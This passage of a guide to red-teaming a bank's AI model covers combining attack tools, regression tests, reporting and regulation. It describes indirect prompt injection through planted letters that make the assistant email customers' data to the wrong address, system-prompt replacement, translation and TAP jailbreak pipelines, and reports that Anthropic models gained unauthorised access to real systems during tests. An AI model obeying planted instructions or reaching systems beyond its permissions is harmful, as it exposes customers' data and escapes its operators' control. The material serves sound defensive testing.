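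The testers then replay all 87 confirmed cases, running those that involve the language model more than once. Eighty-two of the 87 no longer work. The other five, in which a user claims to be staff, still work occasionally. A new PyRIT search also finds another way to make the assistant believe such a claim, though the assistant can no longer reach other customers' letters. The bank closes six findings and keeps the third open.

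The assistant now completes 54 of the 60 ordinary tasks, down from 57 before the repair. In all three new failures, the customer wanted a form sent to an address that was not on the account. The bank accepts these failures and tells customers to update their address first. Without the baseline, the bank would not have known that the repair caused the failures.

### A common record

The testers could merge these results only because they recorded the same kinds of details for every attempt. A record from the planted-letter test might contain the following.

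| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Run and case | Run 3107, case 44 |
| Target | Assistant build 212, with the model version, instructions, tools and temperature |
| Attack | Planted letter 17, PyRIT version, random seed |
| Input | The text as sent, and the original if a tool encoded it |
| Reply and actions | The reply, the tool calls and the test mailbox afterwards |
| Automatic verdict | Success, from version 2 of the mailbox check |
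| Human verdict | Confirmed, with the reviewer's name and reason |

The record has to include what each score means as well as the number. A high score from a garak detector means that the attack worked, while a "pass" in Promptfoo means that the target resisted. The tools also count different things. garak's main rate counts replies, but PyRIT's 21 successes in the example were whole runs, so an average of the two rates would be meaningless.

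Benchmark researchers have a similar problem. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on a well-known knowledge test with one harness and 48.8 with another. The paper proposes a shared file format that records who ran a test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the scores mean. An optional second file stores each prompt and reply, including an agent's tool calls.

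The format accepts incomplete records because much of the old data is incomplete. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, fewer than 25% of the results collected so far disclosed important settings such as temperature. The bank can record this information when it runs its own tests, so it should require every field.

Batzner and colleagues provide converters for three harnesses, including Inspect. The bank would probably have to write its own for garak and PyRIT. It should also keep its records out of the project's public database, since they would show outsiders how to attack the assistant.

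### Duplicates and conflicting verdicts

Two hits with identical text are easy to match. It is harder to see that a planted letter and a direct call to the email tool exposed the same fault. Testers can check whether one repair stops both attacks. If restricting the email tool stops only one, they should treat them as separate cases.

They should link duplicates to one case instead of deleting them, because the bank needs all ten attempts with letter 17 to calculate how often that letter works. Batzner and colleagues do the same with published scores, giving every run its own identifier and keeping conflicting results side by side in the database.

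Tools often disagree about whether an attack succeeded. *AMT-X* (2026) criticises PyRIT and garak for leaving this judgement to a single generic scorer. In the bank's assessment, the testers use a language model to recheck the 118 prompts that garak flagged. The model rates 40 of them as successful. Human reviewers confirm 28 of those 40, plus three that the model had rated as unsuccessful. If the testers had kept only the 40 prompts that both garak and the model counted as successes, they would have lost three real successes and kept 12 false ones.

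When verdicts conflict, hard evidence, such as the contents of the test mailbox, should settle the matter if it is available. Otherwise a person should decide, and the testers should record all the verdicts so that they can calculate each judge's error rate. If two people read the same reply and disagree, the bank's policy is probably unclear. The person responsible for that policy should decide what counts as a failure, and the testers should then recheck similar cases.

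### Combinations that practitioners have built

Red Hat, a business software company, has combined several of these stages into one automated pipeline. One model generates harmful requests, a custom harness based on garak attacks the target, and a judge model scores the replies. The target can be a model alone or a model with its filters. A user can start the pipeline with a single request to a service called EvalHub.

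Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* explains the order of attacks. The pipeline first sends each request unchanged. Requests that the target refuses go on to the next technique, and only those that it still refuses continue further:

1. Replace the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) with hostile instructions.
2. Combine those instructions with altered wording.
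3. Translate the request, by default into Chinese.
4. Run TAP.

This saves money, because the expensive TAP search runs only on requests that the target has refused at every earlier stage. But the results are easy to misread. Suppose the target complies with 10 of 100 requests as written, another 40 after the pipeline replaces the system prompt, 5 more after translation and 9 more under TAP. The pipeline reports an ASR of 64%, because it counts success at any stage.

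A customer of the bank cannot replace the system prompt, so that figure may overstate the risk from the chat window. Subtracting those 40 requests leaves 24%, but that could be too low, because the pipeline never tried translation or TAP on them. The true figure for a customer using these techniques could be anywhere from 24% to 64%. The bank should run the test again with the system-prompt attacks turned off.

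The pipeline also counts any HTTP error from the target as a refusal, without sending the response to the judge. That makes sense if a filter blocks requests by returning an error, but errors from an overloaded server would also make the target look safer. The bank should count errors separately from refusals.

Users can add their own categories of harm. Red Hat's example, for a bank, includes investment advice, executives' pay and customers' reports of suspicious activity. Somebody has to read the categories carefully. A bank would probably want its assistant to help a customer report fraud, but a judge that treats the last category as forbidden would mark that help as a failure.

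By default, the pipeline can reuse generated requests when the categories stay the same, which makes it easier to compare two versions of an assistant. Red Hat offers the feature as a technology preview and advises against using it in production. The judge receives only replies, so the bank would still need its own tests of the document search and the mailbox.

*BlackIce* (Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, 2025) puts 14 open-source tools into one container, a package that runs the same way on different computers. The tools include garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo, Giskard, CyberSecEval, Fickling and ART, so the container covers model files and classical models as well as language models. It also fixes the version of each tool, which helps a team repeat a test months later.

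These tools are hard to install together. ART and two other older tools need software that conflicts with PyRIT's, so Kaplan and colleagues had to isolate them. Their paper also uses "static" in another sense, for tools that users run from the command line without writing code. BlackIce makes the tools easier to start, but the paper describes no common format for their results.

IBM's *ARES* (Nedoshivina, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards combining attacks, with 19 plugins, including ones for garak, PyRIT and CyberSecEval. A user can choose several attacks and several judges in one settings file and get one report, which makes disagreements between judges easier to spot. ARES does not check model files, and its documentation lists supply-chain risks as unsupported. Its quickstart example tests only a handful of requests and looks for refusals by keyword, so a good result there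 is weak evidence that a model is safe.

According to AWS's *Responsible AI in action*, the consultancy Data Reply first tests models with automated tools such as Giskard. Models that pass go to human testers, and only then into the register of approved models. This order keeps people from wasting time on models with obvious faults, but a model that the automatic judge fails by mistake may never reach a person who could notice the error.

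None of these four descriptions includes a test of whether the combination finds more real weaknesses than the same tools run separately. The reasons for combining the tools are convenience, repeatability and the different kinds of attack each one covers.

### Regression tests in software delivery

After the assessment, the 87 confirmed cases become regression tests. Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, recommends that the scorer for each saved attack check only for the behaviour the red teamer reported. For letter 17, the scorer should check whether an email went to the wrong address, and other tests should cover the quality of the reply.

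Because a language model's replies vary, one failed replay of an attack doesn't show that the fault is gone. If an attack works 20% of the time, the bank has to run it 14 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Running 25 serious attacks 14 times each would take 350 calls, or about 12 minutes at two seconds per call.

Promptfoo can automate much of this. Its *Retry Strategy* describes a feature that saves successful attacks on a target and adds them to later scans of that target. The feature identifies the target by its label, so the bank would need to keep the assistant's label the same across releases.

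Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* shows how to run ordinary tests whenever a developer proposes a change, and red-team scans every day. It also shows how to tag each result with the version of the code, so that a developer can trace a sudden rise in successful attacks to a particular change. The bank would have to adapt two parts of the examples:

- The ordinary tests start only when somebody edits the prompts or Promptfoo's own settings. A new model, a new document index or wider permissions for the email tool would not trigger them.
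- One example blocks a release if fewer than 95% of tests pass, but the calculation leaves out tests that ended in an error. If 90 of 100 tests crashed and the other ten passed, the result would be 100%.

A single threshold is also too crude for security. With 200 saved attacks, a 95% threshold would allow ten to succeed, and one of those might leak customers' balances. Braintrust points out that two versions can have the same pass rate while failing on different attacks. The bank should therefore block any change that lets a serious saved attack succeed, whatever the overall pass rate, and compare the other results case by case.

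| When | What the bank runs |
|---|---|
| Every change to the model, instructions, filter, search or tools | Serious saved attacks, direct tests of search and email, and the 60 ordinary tasks |
| Every release | All saved attacks, the full fixed-probe scan, a new adaptive search and new planted letters, with people checking the hits. A file scan if any model file has changed |
| Every retraining of the fraud classifier | The 19 saved evasions and a short new search |
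| Every year | A review of the threat model, a full manual exercise, a penetration test, a poisoning test and new measurements of the judges' errors |

If the bank switches to another base model or lets the assistant issue refunds, it should test again without waiting for the yearly exercise, because either change makes much of the old evidence out of date.

### What a small team can leave out

A small team can skip stages that address threats it doesn't face. A company that uses a hosted model has no model files to scan, though it should still check any skills and tool descriptions its agent loads. A team that has already chosen its model can skip public benchmarks, but it still needs ordinary tasks to measure the side effects of repairs. If a chatbot uses public web pages to answer questions and has no access to tools or private data, a short fixed-probe scan and a day of manual testing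 may be enough.

The bank's assistant can read private letters and send email, so even a team with only three days should test those abilities. The team could spend the first day on the threat model and direct tests of search and email, the second on 20 planted letters, and the third running a small selection of garak's probes and reading every hit. This plan would leave out adaptive attacks, and the team should state that in its report. The team would still have a good chance of finding the two most serious faults in the example, neither of which requires a clever jailbreak.

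## What should a standard assessment include and report?

An outsider could not judge the seven findings from the bank's assessment without knowing what the testers were allowed to attack, what they left out and how they decided that an attack had worked. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, interviewed experts and joined real red teaming exercises to learn how companies did this work. Its report, *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), describes a field without industry standards, in which evaluators found it hard to know what a good assessment looked like. Several detailed guides have appeared since then, and they agree more than their different layouts suggest.

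### What the main guides ask for

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) sorts tests into four areas, each with a checklist: the model, its implementation, the infrastructure, and the behaviour of the running system. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the tests of the running system cover business processes and how AI components affect one another.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* instead follows the course of an attack through eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases in July when it announced that the manual was open for public comment. During reconnaissance, testers might use the way a target refuses requests to work out which family of models it uses. In the persistence phase,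 they check whether an attack can outlast one conversation by corrupting an agent's memory or tools. For remediation, they provide a way to detect each confirmed attack in production. The bank, for example, could set up an alert for whenever the assistant tries to write to an address that is not on the customer's account.

OWASP's AI Exchange, a separate project, has eight general steps, plus procedures for evasion and prompt injection. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has 15 steps and covers organisation in more detail. Five of the steps come before anyone designs an attack, including setting a budget, hiring outside help and agreeing whom to alert if something goes wrong. Testers try individual prompts before attacking the complete system, and stakeholders review a draft of the report before it becomes final.

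| Guide | How it divides the work | Classical models | Notable addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI Red Teaming Guide | Four areas to examine | Outside its scope | A checklist for each area |
| GenAI Red Teaming Manual | Eight phases of an engagement | Outside its scope | A way to detect each confirmed attack |
| AI Exchange | Eight steps, plus procedures for particular threats | Covered | Untested threats count as findings |
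| Japan AI Safety Institute's guide | 15 steps | Some general attack methods only | Roles, budget and escalation |

All four guides extend testing beyond the model itself. The three that describe a sequence of work start with planning and continue until someone has dealt with the findings. But a team that relied on either GenAI document would not test the bank's fraud classifier, and the Japanese guide is written for systems built on language models. So the bank needs the AI Exchange, or something like it, for the classifier.

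The guides differ over weaknesses that do no harm by themselves, such as a reply that reveals the names of internal functions. The Japan AI Safety Institute considers it essential to correct these, because an attacker could use them as a step towards something worse. OWASP lets the owner set aside attacks whose success would be an acceptable risk. Fixing everything takes a lot of work, and some weaknesses of language models have no fix, so OWASP's approach is more practical. The Japanese argument is still a good reason to record every accepted weakness, since a new tool or permission could make one dangerous later.

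### A minimum list

The following list combines the steps the guides share with the facts readers need to interpret a result. None of the guides contains this exact list.

| Item | Why the report needs it |
|---|---|
| Written permission and limits | Testers and owners can otherwise disagree afterwards about what the testers were free to do |
| System description, including tools, data, filters and permissions | A result for the model alone may not apply to the complete assistant |
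| Threat model | The same weakness can be serious with one kind of attacker and irrelevant with another |
| Coverage table that names untested areas | Readers may otherwise take silence about a threat as a sign of safety |
| Versions and settings of the target and the tools | Nobody can repeat the test, or tell whether an update has made it obsolete, without them |
| Attacks and budgets | Finding nothing in 5,000 varied attempts is much stronger evidence than finding nothing in 50 |
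| Judge accuracy | False alarms can outnumber real successes |
| Findings with evidence and reproduction rates | Developers have to recreate a fault, and the rate tells them how often to rerun the attack after a repair |
| Severity, with reasons | Managers have to decide what to fix first and may reject the testers' assumptions |
| Fixes, each with an owner, or the name of whoever accepted the risk | A weakness that belongs to nobody tends to stay open |
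| Retest results | A repair can fail, or can stop the system from doing its ordinary work |

For a simple chatbot, all this might fit on two or three pages. Ofcom also advises firms to keep the option of cancelling a release if a system proves too vulnerable. Before testing starts, when nobody yet knows whether the launch date is at risk, managers should write down which results would lead them to cancel.

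### Permission and the Cathedral dispute

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party sales, HR and IT software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral said it had worked under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers and had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

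Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said it had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. The company accused Cathedral of not following all the programme's rules, not disclosing all its testing, and exaggerating the implications for national security. According to a spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic shut off the access the same day. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that, on that account, the 12 hours cover only the successful part of the search.

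The published rules leave room for disagreement about how far a researcher may go to prove a flaw. Under the bug bounty policy that Anthropic posted in May 2026, researchers must exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove that it exists, avoid opening data, and keep none of it. One researcher might open a single salary record as proof, while another might open several systems to show how far the flaw reached, and both could say they had done the minimum. Anthropic makes the final decision about whether a researcher acted in good faith, so one who misjudges the limit could lose the company's promise not to take legal action.

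The rules also leave unclear whether suppliers' software was in scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excluded any system that a third party owned or ran. The May 2026 text does not state this exclusion, and by then Anthropic had moved vulnerability reports from its older disclosure programme to the bug bounty.

A test can break the rules and still find a real weakness. Alex Stamos, a security executive whom *The Washington Post* asked to review Cathedral's draft report, thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the newspaper's story, reports his view. In late October, Cathedral's report was still a draft, and no independent party had settled the dispute over the rules.

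The bank can avoid most of this by agreeing on a few points in writing:

- Which systems may the testers attack, and has each system's owner agreed? The bank cannot give permission for an attack on its email provider.
- What should they do once they have proved that access is possible? The safest rule is to stop, call a named person and open nothing else.
- What must they log, how long may they keep it, and who may publish what?

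Testers who use invented customers seldom need to open a real record. Some tests are illegal even if the owner agrees to them. For example, Ofcom says firms cannot try to generate child sexual abuse material, because making or possessing it is a crime in the UK.

A written limit also needs a technical check. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. Before each run, the bank's testers can try to reach an outside address from the sandbox and confirm that the attempt fails.

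### Using lists of threats without hiding the gaps

Published lists help a team notice threats it has forgotten. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications ranks common weaknesses, and a companion list covers agents. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems, is useful for planning an attack with several steps. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues also covers classical models, and sorts the attacks on them into evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, so a company doesn't have to match them itself.

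The rankings changed when OWASP (2026) released a new Top 10 in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more power to act than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. Improper output handling, in which other software trusts a model's output without checking it, fell from fifth to tenth. According to 7ASecurity's *OWASP AI Top 10 2026* (2026), the 2026 edition was the first based partly on data from real incidents.

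Incident data make the list more credible, but they include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. A general ranking is also a poor guide to one company's risks. If the bank's website displayed the assistant's replies without removing code, a reply could run a script in a customer's browser. That would be serious even though it falls under the lowest-ranked item on the list.

The bank should therefore base its coverage table on the threats it faces, then use the lists to check for any it missed. Part of the table might look like this, with numbers from the invented assessment.

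| Threat to the bank | Category in a published list | What the testers did | What they left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted letter controls the assistant | Indirect prompt injection (NIST) | 50 letters, ten tries each | Instructions hidden in images |
| The assistant emails the wrong person | Excessive agency (OWASP) | Direct calls with ten addresses | Attachments |
| A thief alters a payment | Evasion (NIST) | Changes to 400 fraudulent payments | Fraud spread over several accounts |
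| Criminals corrupt the training data | Poisoning (NIST) | Nothing | Everything, until the yearly test |
| A reply runs code in a browser | Improper output handling (OWASP) | Nothing | Everything |

For each category, an assessment should report the number of different attacks and the number of tries. Without these numbers, a supplier could say it had "covered the OWASP Top 10" after sending one prompt per category. Suppose the assistant has a weakness in each of the ten categories, and the supplier chooses an attack for each that works 20% of the time. Trying each attack once would reveal only two of the ten weaknesses on average. There would be about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of finding none, and the supplier could then report full coverage and no failures. Trying each attack 14 times would reveal between nine and ten weaknesses on average, but the report would claim the same coverage.

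Mapping results to more frameworks doesn't add evidence. One misdirected email could match an entry in OWASP's list, a technique in ATLAS and several controls in the crosswalk, but it is still one result. The mapping helps an auditor find the relevant result, and the report should show the number of separate tests next to it.

### Findings and severity

Anthropic's bug bounty rules set a sensible standard for a finding. Researchers have to supply steps that others can repeat and a working demonstration. Anthropic may close reports that contain only a scanner's false alarms or a theoretical flaw, and it pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same cause. A red team's report on a language model also needs the reproduction rate. In the bank's example, nine of the 50 planted letters worked at least once, succeeding in 38 of their 90 tries, or about 42%. The rate over all 500 tries was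 7.6%. The developers need the rate for each successful letter, because an attacker who finds one that works will use it again.

People often disagree about severity even when they agree on what happened. Anthropic and Cathedral gave broadly similar lists of the systems the agents reached. Cathedral used the result to warn US companies that ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organisations, while Anthropic stressed that the models and customers' conversations had remained out of reach. Some of this disagreement comes from confusing what an attacker took with what the attacker could have taken next. A report can reduce the confusion by stating the two separately and marking the second as an estimate.

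The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the common scale in software security, runs from 0 to 10. It suits a flaw in the bank's PDF reader, but it has no field for how often an attack works on a model that answers partly at random, and it was not designed to rate bad financial advice. For agents, OWASP suggests four other factors: how much the agent can do without approval, whether an attack's effect lasts into later sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it.

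The email fault is severe on these factors. The assistant sends messages without asking anyone, a planted letter stays in the store until somebody removes it, and the bank cannot recall an email. The fault can't spread, because the assistant works alone. The old fee sheet also keeps affecting conversations, but the bank can correct the answers and refund customers.

Content is harder to rate because the harm depends on the setting. OWASP asks how easily users could find a dangerous answer elsewhere, and whether a price a chatbot quotes by mistake would be legally binding. The bank's lawyers can probably answer the second question better than its testers.

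Combining harm and likelihood into one number can also rank a minor, common failure above a rare, severe one. Suppose the bank rates harm and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies the ratings. A leak of every customer's data, with a harm of 5 and a likelihood of 1, scores 5. A slightly wrong overdraft fee, with a harm of 2 and a likelihood of 5, scores 10. The bank should report the two ratings separately and review the most harmful outcomes on their own, however rare they seem. The likelihood rating is often less reliable than the harm rating because it depends on guesses about attackers.

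### Hiring outside testers

OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* lists a set of criteria, now at version 1.0, for assessing companies that sell red-teaming services or automated tools. The bank can use the minimum list for the same purpose when it first meets a vendor. It can ask for an old report with the client's details removed, then check whether the report lists untested areas, gives the judge's error rates and separates confirmed findings from raw hits. It should also ask who reads the hits and whether customers' data would leave the bank's machines.

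Easy targets and lenient judges both raise a vendor's success rate, so a high rate doesn't show that the vendor is skilled. The bank could learn more by leaving a known fault in the test copy, such as an email tool that can send to any address, and seeing whether the vendor finds it. One fault is a small sample, but a vendor that only sends stock prompts through the chat window would probably miss it.

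Companies that sell tests also help write the guides. NeuralTrust contributed to OWASP's guide, and the appendix features NeuralTrust's multi-turn jailbreak, Echo Chamber. The technique may well be useful, but a mention in the guide does not mean that OWASP has tested the vendor's product.

### Which laws and standards call for adversarial testing?

The EU AI Act sets the most explicit duty to test. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class meant for the most capable models, must carry out and document adversarial testing. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter lists red teaming as an evaluation method and generally calls for independent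 outside evaluators to take part.

This duty falls on the developer of the bank's model, if the model is capable enough to qualify. The developer's tests would focus on large-scale dangers, such as help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, and would reveal almost nothing about whether the bank's assistant can email one customer's balance to another.

The Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan. Article 15 requires these systems to withstand attacks, including data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but it does not prescribe red teaming. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

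The list of high-risk uses excludes fraud detection, so these rules probably would not apply to the bank's classifier. They probably would not apply to an assistant that only answers questions and forwards forms either. A bank in the EU would have stronger duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. It requires banks to test their IT systems regularly, and banks selected by supervisors must also undergo a realistic attack exercise at least every three years. Such a test could well include an assistant connected to customer data.

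In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its 2024 profile for generative AI are voluntary, though a contract that refers to them can make them binding on a company. The profile recommends red teaming among many other measures. A 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share their red-team results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In the UK, Ofcom wrote in 2024 that it might later recommend red teaming in its codes for online services, but its paper imposed no duty.

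ISO/IEC is working on a specification for red teaming, and a broader standard, ISO/IEC 27090, covers security threats to AI systems. OWASP's *AI Exchange* lists ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act among the documents it helped shape. A team that organises its tests around the AI Exchange now will therefore probably have less to change when auditors start using the formal standards.
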